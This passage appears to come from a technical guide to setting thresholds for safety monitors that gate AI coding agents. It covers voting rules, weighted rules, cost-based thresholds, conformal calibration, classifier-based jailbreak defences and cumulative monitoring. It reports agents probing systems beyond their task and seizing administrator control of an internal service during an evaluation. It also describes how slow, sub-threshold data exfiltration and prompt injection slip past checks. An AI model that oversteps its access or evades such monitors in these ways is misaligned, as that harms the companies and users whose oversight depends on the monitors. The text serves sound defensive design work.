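When one of three sensors fails, plant operators often choose 1-of-2 voting, in which either remaining sensor can trigger a stop. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Voting Logic in Safety Instrumented System (SIS)*, a platform can then keep running and still meet its safety requirement. Software can easily end up with 2-of-2 by accident. If a program adds up the reports and compares the total with 2, it counts a crashed check as a zero, so both remaining checks must report a violation to trigger a stop. OpenAI's Guardrails library had this kind of default.

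The long-run average miss rate understates the risk during an outage. If each check independently fails to return a result 1% of the time, and the software counts a missing result as no violation, the average rises only from 2.8% to 3.3%. But while one check is down, the miss rate is 19%, and an outage may last for hours.

With a 2-of-4 rule, the system misses 0.37% of dangerous actions and stops 0.06% of harmless ones. If one check fails, the software can ignore it and continue with 2-of-3. The reactor in the NRC document works this way, and an interlock prevents staff from bypassing the same quantity in two channels at once. The rules in 2011 gave operators 72 hours to deal with one broken channel but required a shutdown for two, even though the remaining two could still trip the reactor. In Westinghouse's report, Andrachek and colleagues argued that running for 24 hours with two channels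 out would add an acceptably small risk.

None of this helps if each check covers a different rule. If the company's export check is down, the deletion check can't replace it, because it doesn't examine where data is going. The company could hold every command that might send data out and let the others run, so that only the work the missing check was supposed to protect is disrupted.

### Adding up weights

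A weighted sum lets serious rules count for more. Let xᵢ be 1 if check i reports a violation and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the weight of its rule. The system stops the action when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

where T is the containment threshold. A k-of-n rule is the special case in which every weight is 1 and T = k.

Suppose the company gives a weight of 6 to sending out customer data, 5 to deleting production data and 2 to leaving the task's scope, and sets T at 7. The original command triggers the first two checks but not the third, so it scores 11 and stops. Copying the table to an outside address without deleting anything scores only 6, so it runs. The company could lower T to 6, but sending out customer data would then be enough to stop a command, and adding its weight to the others would make no difference.

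Averaging severity scores can hide a serious violation. Suppose each check returns a severity from 0 to 10, and a command scores 9 for a leak and 0 on two other checks. Its average is 3. If the company then adds seven rules about file names and formatting, which the command obeys, the average falls to 0.9, even though the command is just as harmful. Using the highest severity instead of the average avoids this.

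A sum can also count one fact several times. Suppose the agent correctly deletes and rebuilds a test table, but a faulty lookup labels the test database as production. All three checks use the lookup, so one reports a deletion, another a leak because the agent saved a copy on the test server, and the third an action outside the task. The score is 13, higher than the 11 for the real disaster, and even the "all" rule stops the command. If the lookup makes this mistake for 1% of harmless commands, the false-positive rate under "all" is at least 1%, ten thousand times the rate in the first table. One remedy is to group reports that depend on the same fact and count only the largest weight in each group.

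*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) deals with part of this problem by merging redundant rules before applying them. ShieldAgent is an agent that checks another agent's actions. It uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, turns them into logical formulas and splits compound rules into simple ones. When the other agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves only the rules for that type of action. It then uses search tools, classifiers and generated code to determine which of the rules' conditions are true.

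It learns a weight θ for each rule from labelled examples. The probability it assigns to a situation is proportional to

exp(sum of θ over all the rules that hold)

ShieldAgent computes this once with the action and once without it, and allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the user sets. If the two probabilities add up to 1 and the rules only forbid things, the left side equals −tanh(W/2), where W is the total weight of the violated rules. So the decision is a weighted sum with a threshold. If every weight is 1 and ε is −0.6, an action that breaks one rule gets −0.46 and runs, while an action that breaks two gets −0.76 and stops. A serious violation can therefore still get through if its learned weight is small compared with the tolerance. Setting ε to 0 turns the system into a stop on any violation.

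Chen and colleagues don't want to treat every rule as absolute, because some extracted rules may be wrong or unimportant, and enforcing them all strictly would raise the false-positive rate. They tested ShieldAgent on about 3,100 recorded trajectories from six web environments, in which two kinds of attack had caused an agent to break its policies, along with safe trajectories for the same instructions. Human annotators reviewed the labels. The reported results are averages over the two kinds of attack.

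| Method | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question to a model about the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
| One question per rule, stop on any violation | 81.8% | 16.6% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guard agent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 32.5 |

The second row shows how false alarms build up when a policy has many rules. That method made about 29 queries per sample. If each query tested one rule and the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of only 0.6% per rule would produce the 16.6%.

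The comparison doesn't show that weighting made the difference, since ShieldAgent also has better tools, two specially trained models and fewer duplicate rules. The 11.3% improvement reported in the abstract matches the relative gain over the stop-on-any method. Its lead over GuardAgent, which has the best average of the other three, is about 8 percentage points. ShieldAgent was also less impressive as a live adviser to a web agent. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 23–68% to 51–81%, depending on the website, so roughly a fifth or more still broke a rule.

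### Rules that nothing can outweigh

Ranking the rules keeps a severe violation from being obscured when scores are added together. The company puts a few rules in an absolute tier, and a reported violation of any of them stops the action whatever the other checks find. The system computes a score or asks for approval only if no absolute rule is violated. In ShieldAgent's terms, an absolute rule has an infinite weight. Auto mode's hard denials also work this way.

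In the customer-table example, the company might make the ban on sending out customer data absolute. It could let the developer waive the ban on deletion by typing the name of the production database, and waive the limit on scope by adding that database to the task. Even with both waivers, the system would block the original command because it would still send out customer data. The agent could then submit the deletion as a separate command.

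Making a rule absolute does not lower its miss rate, so if the export check misses 10% of leaks, it will still miss 10%. False alarms also do more harm, because nobody can overrule them. Ten absolute rules, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly block 9.6% of harmless commands. The absolute tier should probably be short and consist mostly of rules that software can test exactly, such as requiring a destination to be on the company's list. It also needs a fallback for when every available action breaks an absolute rule.

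### Writing the rules as code

A company can write such rules as code instead of leaving a model to interpret a policy. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for this purpose. A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. With invented condition names, the export rule might look like this:

```
rule @stop_customer_export
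trigger
    before_action
check
    reads_customer_data
    !is_internal_destination
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each condition is a short function that examines the user's request and the trajectory so far, then returns true or false. A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. A rule can stop the agent, refer the decision to the user, have the model reconsider, or replace the proposed action with a prepared one.

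AgentSpec combines "all" and "any". A rule applies only when all its conditions are true, and the system enforces every rule that applies. If each of the two conditions above misses 10% of the cases it should catch, and their errors are independent, the rule misses 19% of leaks. The language definition includes no ranking, so if one rule prompts the developer about a command and another stops it, the company would have to decide which response takes priority.

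Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% seems to exclude 58 attempts from two categories in which the agent ran code but did not carry out the risky instruction. Excluding them gives 333 out of 364, or 91%. The researchers then examined the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

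With the rules in force, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system using rules adapted from earlier work obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical coding task, so such rules are fast enough to use as a gate.

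These results probably overstate performance. The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. All of the coding instructions were also risky, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate for ordinary programming.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples, then tested those rules on cases the model had not seen. The rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which would stop it from watering a plant. The household results are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases stopped, but also report a recall of 70.96%. The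 rules therefore missed either 4% or 29% of the risky cases.

### Properties that are dangerous only together

An agent's properties can each be acceptable alone but unacceptable in combination. A list of forbidden actions can't capture this, because the agent hasn't done anything on the list. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) described the best-known case, an agent with access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and a way to communicate externally. Such an agent can follow instructions planted in that content and send the private data to whoever wrote them.

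Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this idea into a design rule in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable form of validation.

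Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads incoming mail (A), has access to the whole inbox (B) and can send replies (C). The developer can remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, remove B by running it without access to sensitive data, or limit C by requiring a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. An internal coding agent needs B and C to be useful, so Meta suggests filtering everything it reads by author.

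Formally, this is an "all" rule because it applies only when A, B and C are all true. If three classifiers had to detect the properties during a session, each with a 10% miss rate, the system would miss 27.1% of the dangerous combinations. Meta's approach mostly avoids this problem because the developer uses permissions to remove a property in advance. The limit applies to the whole session. Outside text that an agent read at step 3 can still influence it at step 40, so a gate that examines one command at a time would need a record of what the agent has read.

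Another of Willison's reasons for removing a property instead of filtering for attacks is that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, and an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets past such a filter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them, and most failed more than 90% of the time. Newer models resisted attacks far better in tests that Anthropic commissioned, but those tests repeated a fixed set of scenarios and may reveal little about an attacker who keeps adapting.

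Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while C also includes changes such as deletions. Posting soon afterwards on Hacker News as simonw (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. This exception would replace the rule, since any agent with all three properties already has A and C. The stricter version would also require supervision for Meta's own example of a web research assistant, which reads arbitrary pages and fills in forms.

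The coding agent in the running example has property B because it holds production credentials, and property C because it can delete tables and send data out. If it reads only text written inside the company, it complies with the Rule of Two but can still destroy the customer table by confusing two names. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. If the agent also reads public web pages, it has all three properties, and the rule requires supervision of the whole session, including the command that copies and deletes the table.

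## Choosing the threshold for a single check

Someone has to choose a check's threshold, the lowest score at which it reports a violation. Suppose the company's export check scores every command from 0 to 100. The scores of harmless commands form a bell curve centred on 30 and those of dangerous commands form one centred on 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely.

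Suppose also that the company's agents put 100,000 actions a day through this check, and 10 of those actions are dangerous. If a false stop costs $5 in lost time and a miss costs $50,000, the company can compare thresholds by the total cost of false stops and misses at each one.

| Stop at a score of | Harmless actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | False stops per day | Misses per day | Daily cost |
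|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.9% | 0.13% | 15,864 | 0.01 | $80,000 |
| 45 | 6.7% | 0.62% | 6,680 | 0.06 | $36,500 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2,275 | 0.23 | $22,700 |
| 55 | 0.62% | 6.7% | 621 | 0.67 | $36,500 |
| 60 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 135 | 1.59 | $80,000 |

A *ROC curve* plots the share of dangerous actions caught against the share of harmless actions stopped, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the company along this curve, so one error rate falls as the other rises, and lowering both requires a better check. If extra information raised the centre of the dangerous scores from 70 to 80, the best threshold would be 55, and mistakes would cost about $6,200 a day.

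### What each mistake costs

The cheapest threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, given its score, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the action run has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Stopping is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

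With the costs above, the right-hand side is 5 / 50,005, or about 1 in 10,000. The company should therefore stop a command even if it is 99.9% sure that the command is harmless.

The cost rule applies to the probability of danger, so the company has to convert the check's score, which is not itself a percentage chance of danger. It multiplies the odds of danger before the check by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the score is among dangerous actions than among harmless ones. At a score of 50, the two bell curves are equally high, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. That happens to equal the rule's cut-off, so 50 is the cheapest threshold. At a score of 60, the ratio is about 55 and the probability rises to about 1 in 180.

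Nobody knows exactly what a leaked customer table would cost, but a rough estimate may be enough. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, and a miss cost $500 instead of $50,000, the cut-off would rise to about 1% and the best threshold for this check would move from 50 to about 62. The company could also set a lower threshold for commands that send customer data out than for edits that a developer can undo.

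### When nearly every stop is a mistake

Suppose the check has auto mode's error rates of 0.4% false positives and 17% misses. Of the same 100,000 actions a day, it would stop about 400 harmless ones and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, so only about 2% of its stops would be correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a fiftieth of its current level, for half of the stops to be correct.

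A check can be worth having even when 98% of its stops are wrong. At $5 each, 400 false stops cost $2,000 a day, while the 8.3 dangerous actions that the check catches on an average day would have cost $415,000. False stops are a much bigger problem if a person has to investigate every stop, because each one then costs more than $5 and the reviewer learns to expect a false alarm.

False stops also accumulate within a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false stop if errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster in projects with unusual commands, so some developers would have many false stops and others none.

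Whether 55% is tolerable depends on what a stop does, which the designers can choose. If every stop ended the session and wasted $100 of work, the cost rule's cut-off would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500, and the company would have to let riskier actions run. Anthropic says a false stop in auto mode usually leads to only one retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in total, the session stops and asks a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process ends.

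A low cost per false stop may justify a much more cautious threshold. At $5 per false stop, the mistakes of auto mode's fast filter on its own (8.5% false positives, 6.6% misses) would cost this company about $75,500 a day, against $87,000 for the filter and the reasoning stage together. The full system becomes cheaper once a false stop costs more than about $6.40. But the filter alone would wrongly deny 17 actions in an average session of 200 actions, and about a quarter of such sessions would reach the limit of 20 denials. A false stop therefore costs more when it is the twentieth denial, which halts the job, than when it is the first, which only causes a retry.

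### Setting a threshold from held-out examples

The cost rule needs a reliable probability, which many monitors don't provide. The company can instead decide what miss rate it will accept and use *calibration* to find a threshold that meets it. This means running the check on labelled examples outside the training data and setting the threshold from the results.

Simply choosing the threshold that gives a 5% miss rate on those examples would be slightly too optimistic, because the next action isn't among them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a correction that comes with a guarantee. Let λ measure how cautious the check is, so that raising λ lowers the score needed for a stop. The method chooses

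λ̂ = the smallest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R̂ₙ(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration examples, R̂ₙ(λ) is the average loss on them, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. To control the miss rate, the company uses only dangerous examples and counts a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so B = 1. If the check misses k of the n examples, the condition becomes

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

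The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen action as a miss, which is the worst case. With 199 dangerous examples and a target of 5%, k can be at most 9, so the company picks the highest score threshold at which the check misses no more than 9 of them.

The method works with any scoring model, but with a poor one the threshold will stop a lot of harmless work. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that marks polyps in images of the gut. They defined the loss as the share of polyp pixels the software missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target loss of 10%, checked the result on 781 others and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

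The guarantee holds only on average, over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. With 199 examples and 9 misses, the true miss rate of the chosen threshold will usually be between about 2% and 8%. A company that needs more certainty about its own threshold has to collect more examples or aim for a lower miss rate.

The guarantee also requires that more caution never increases the loss. A single check's misses meet this condition, since lowering the threshold can't make the check miss an action it caught before. The harm an agent does over a whole task may not, because a lower threshold could block a mildly risky command and lead the agent to try a worse one that the check doesn't recognise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026)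 extends the guarantees to some procedures that don't meet the condition.

### When the data change

The calibration examples must also resemble the actions the check will later be used on. More precisely, the old examples and the new action must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose the company calibrates its check to miss 5% of dangerous actions, and then a tenth of dangerous actions begin to come from a new tool whose commands the check never catches. The miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%, although neither the check nor the threshold has changed.

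Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general limit on the damage:

expected loss ≤ α + B × Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁), for i = 1 to n

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of a calibration example and the new action. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. This limit is very loose because the distances add up over all the examples. With 199 examples, a distance of 0.01 for each adds 1.99 to the limit, even though a miss rate can't exceed 1.

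A better remedy is to reweight the calibration examples. If database commands are twice as common in production as in the calibration set, each database example counts double. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines such weights with a guarantee that stays valid as calibration data accumulate, assuming the weights are known. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), large weights may require larger calibration samples. Reweighting can't help with a kind of action that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to reweight. This is likely to be the main problem for an agent with a newly added tool.

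### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented thresholds in use are for checks on conversations. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* check for *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution. A *universal jailbreak* works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, such as chemical or biological weapons.

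A prototype of Anthropic's classifier system withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests, according to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The updated version, which used one classifier for the user's input and one for the model's output, cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for AI models. The updated version also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by an estimated 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in the research paper on the classifiers, estimated the cost by counting each classifier's input and output tokens and pricing them at Anthropic's public rates. Anthropic later ran a public competition to break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

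*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares this design with three successors. The first is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The second is a two-stage cascade, which runs a smaller classifier on all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The third, the production system, replaces the smaller classifier with an activation probe and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the larger classifier's at 0.45.

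| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found no attack that got such answers to all eight.

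The reduction in compute is the clearest result. If the last-generation system still added 23.7%, the production system would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the drop from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report, because the last-generation system in their own comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The production system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

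The evidence on robustness is even weaker. If the production system were as weak as the last generation, testers would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

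Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the last-generation and exchange systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes the refusal rate but not the miss rate, which a company could fix instead by using conformal risk control on misses, if it accepted the resulting false stops. On production traffic, the same thresholds refused only 0.073% and 0.038% respectively. In the cascade, the researchers used WildChat to set only the larger classifier's threshold. They set the smaller one's low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, because a false flag at that stage only uses some extra computing.

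An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between users. In a separate comparison, the researchers set a probe and the larger classifier to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The two stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A chemist could therefore face far more false stops than the average user.

### Warn, pause or stop

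With a single threshold, the company can only do nothing or stop. If it has several responses available, it can use a mild one when danger is unlikely and a costly one when danger is likely. It can set the boundaries between responses with the same cost calculation. In this invented example, a miss again costs $50,000.

| Response | Cost if the action is harmless | Chance that a dangerous action still does harm | Cheapest when the probability of danger is |
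|---|---|---|---|
| Let it run | $0 | 100% | below 1 in 10,000 |
| Warn the user | $1 | 80% | from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800 |
| Pause for review | $20 | 10% | from about 1 in 1,800 to 16% |
| Stop the whole job | $1,000 | 0% | above 16% |

For example, a pause costs (1 − p) × $20 + p × $5,000 and a full stop costs (1 − p) × $1,000. The two are equal at p = 980 / 5,980, or about 16%. The boundaries depend heavily on how well the milder responses work. If reviewers missed half the dangerous actions instead of a tenth, the company should stop the whole job once the probability reached about 4%.

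OpenAI has used the middle response for agents that work unattended for long periods. It reports that a monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can continue it if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

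Training runs need a different set of responses. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident commits the company to severity-based thresholds for misalignment during reinforcement learning, with three possible responses: contain it immediately, fix it while the run continues, or fix it before the next run. Halting a large run is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve that for serious cases. Waiting is also risky, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earned a reward. In one run that contributed to the model behind most of the incident, the rate at which agents probed systems outside their task rose during training.

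OpenAI was still deciding in August 2026 which behaviours should trigger which response. The candidates included attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The speed of grading also matters. According to AINews, an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, soon enough to prioritise an investigation but too late to stop the action.

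The incident also shows why the threshold for responding matters as much as the threshold for raising an alert. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Eight days later, after agent activity had made an internal service unavailable, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The tool had detected the activity, but the staff's threshold for stopping the evaluation was too high. A rule that paused the evaluation until someone had explained the alert would have caused some delay but might have prevented much of what followed.

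### Too few dangerous examples

Setting a threshold that limits misses requires examples of dangerous actions, which are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous while somebody is recording. The formula (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α sets a minimum number of calibration examples. Even if a check misses none of them, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 99 examples for a 1% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%. Anthropic's test set for auto mode has 52 real overeager actions, so the lowest miss rate the method could guarantee with them is 1/53, or about 1.9%. If the company asked for 1%, the method would return its most cautious setting, which for a gate could mean stopping everything.

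Using the same examples to tune and to test a check makes the problem worse. Anthropic tuned auto mode's fast filter on those 52 actions and reported its miss rate on them, so the published 6.6% may be too low for new cases. Cunningham and colleagues likewise chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers on the test data. This probably mattered less for the combination of the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

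Synthetic examples are easy to produce in large numbers, which narrows the statistical uncertainty, but they don't help if they differ from real failures. Auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attempts to send data out was a third of its rate on real overeager actions, so a threshold chosen on the synthetic set alone would have looked much safer than it was for ordinary work.

### A new model under an old threshold

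Upgrading a coding agent can change both of a check's error rates, even if the company leaves the check and its threshold alone. Suppose the new model writes longer scripts, which raises the scores of harmless commands by 5 points in the invented export check. At a threshold of 50, the false-positive rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, and developers will notice the extra stops. If the new model's dangerous commands score 5 points lower instead, the miss rate rises by the same 4.4 percentage points, but the number of stops barely changes. To detect the extra misses, the company has to collect dangerous actions from the new model and run the check on them.

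The frequency of danger can change as well. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment. Fewer flags could also mean that the monitor catches less, especially since OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. The cost rule allows a slightly higher threshold if danger really is half as common, but the threshold should come down if the monitor has become less sensitive.

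Activation probes are especially tied to one model, because they read that model's internal numbers. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the production system. Before relying on the production system's figures, they ran it for a month as a *shadow deployment*, recording what it would have refused on real traffic. A company could do the same after each model update. A shadow run measures the rate of stops well, but it reveals misses only if someone also looks for dangerous actions among those the check let through.

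### Loosening after false alarms

Developers see every false stop and complain about it, while a miss may stay hidden for months. This puts steady pressure on the company to raise the threshold. A smaller company whose agents put 1,000 actions a day through the invented check would have about 23 false stops a day at a threshold of 50 and about one at 60. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would also shorten the expected time between misses from 440 days to 63, but the company would still have a 62% chance of getting through the first month without a miss. The change would look like a success for several weeks, although it would more than triple the expected cost of mistakes.

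Incidents create pressure to tighten thresholds. During the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI strengthened its thresholds along with its monitoring and network controls. A company that reacts only to complaints and incidents will tend to loosen its thresholds during quiet periods and tighten them after an incident has already caused damage.

The company can guard against this by writing down the acceptable miss rate in advance and requiring a new calibration on dangerous examples before anyone raises the threshold. It can also respond to complaints without changing the threshold, by making each stop less disruptive or giving the check better information. For example, Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier reads the question alongside the answer. This roughly halved both the refusals on production traffic and the rate at which testers found serious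 weaknesses, but required 50% more computing.

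## Thresholds on behaviour over time

A check that scores one action at a time can allow every step of a session that the company would want to stop. Suppose the coding agent needs realistic test data, so over an afternoon it sends customer records to an outside testing service, 50 at a time. Developers often make small transfers to that service, so each batch scores just under 40 on the export check, below the threshold of 50. After 200 transfers, 10,000 customer records have left the company without triggering a stop.

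Lowering the threshold far enough to catch these transfers would also stop at least 15.9% of harmless actions, so the company needs a second threshold on a quantity that carries over from one step to the next.

### Budgets and counters

A *budget* limits a running total. If the company lets 500 customer records leave per session, the software refuses any transfer that would take the total above 500. A budget doesn't require an estimate of probability, but somebody has to know in advance what to count. The total never falls during a session, so even a harmless session eventually reaches the limit if it runs long enough. An agent that starts a new session gets a new budget, unless the company counts across sessions.

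A *counter* does the same for events. Auto mode, for example, pauses after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can't change either number. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on, but the session total resets only after it reaches 20.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 article, an unattended run ends when it reaches either limit. The current documentation describes a weaker response, in which the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Later actions still go through the usual checks, but the counter no longer ends the run.

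The limit of 20 denials rarely interrupts harmless work. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it takes an average of 20 / 0.004 = 5,000 checked actions to accumulate 20 false denials. If errors are independent, a session with 2,000 checked actions has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the limit.

The same method doesn't work for the rule of three. Cubing 0.004 gives about 1 in 16 million, but retries after a denial are not independent. The agent often tries something similar, and the classifier may block it for the same reason. If it blocked half of these retries, a quarter of all false denials would turn into three in a row, or about one for every 1,000 checked actions. The true share is probably lower, since one retry is usually enough, but Anthropic's article gives no figure.

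A denial counter also misses any action the classifier allows. If an agent kept attempting dangerous actions and the classifier allowed 17% of them, about four would have run by the twentieth denial. The 200 small transfers would never raise the count, because the check didn't deny any of them.

### Adding up weak evidence

Scores below the threshold still contain some information. Suppose that when a session goes wrong, the export check's scores centre on 40 instead of 30, with the same standard deviation of 10. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a score s is then

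log-likelihood ratio = (s − 35) / 10

A score above 35 counts as evidence that the session has gone wrong, and a score below 35 as evidence that it hasn't. Logarithms are convenient because the evidence from successive steps can be added, provided the scores are independent.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test of this kind in the 1940s. His *sequential probability ratio test* adds up the evidence from the first step and stops at one of two limits. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the limits are approximately

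stop the session at ln((1 − β) / α), and accept it as harmless at ln(β / (1 − α))

With α = 1% and β = 10%, the thresholds are 4.5 and −2.3. A session that goes wrong from the start adds 0.5 per step on average, so the test ends after about eight steps.

Wald's test assumes that a session is either good or bad throughout, but an agent can work normally for forty steps and then go wrong. The test would usually have accepted that session as harmless after about five steps, and monitoring would have ended there. Without the lower limit, the total would have fallen to about −20 by step 40, and it would take nearly 50 bad steps to raise it to 4.5.

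In 1954 another statistician, E. S. Page, solved this problem by never letting the total fall below zero. His *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio), with S₀ = 0

The system raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. In this invented run, h is 5 and the agent's behaviour changes after step 4.

| Step | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
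| 1 | 31 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 29 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 44 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 41 | +0.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 46 | +1.1 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 33 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 47 | +1.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 45 | +1.0 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 43 | +0.8 | 5.4 |

No score reaches 50, but the CUSUM crosses its threshold at step 11. Wald's total at that step is only 3.9, because it still includes the four harmless steps at the start.

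With these numbers, the CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 940 harmless steps and takes about 10 steps on average to detect the change. A threshold on single scores with the same false-alarm rate would have to be about 61 and take about 52 steps. But the CUSUM is worse at catching one sudden dangerous action. A score of 70, typical of dangerous commands, adds only 3.5 to the sum, so the company should keep its gate at 50 and run the CUSUM alongside it.

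*SafeDream* (2026) applies Page's CUSUM method to conversations in which a user works towards a forbidden answer over several turns. It cites a proof that the method gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. It also adds an intermediate zone below the threshold, where the system analyses the conversation further before deciding.

CUSUM updates at each step, regardless of how much time has passed since the last one. Many monitors instead let old evidence fade with a fixed half-life, and *Bistable by Construction* (2026) argues that they fail when an agent works at a different pace from the one they were tuned for. If an agent acts once an hour, a monitor with a ten-minute half-life keeps only 1/64 of its evidence from one step to the next, so suspicion hardly builds up.

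### Ville's inequality

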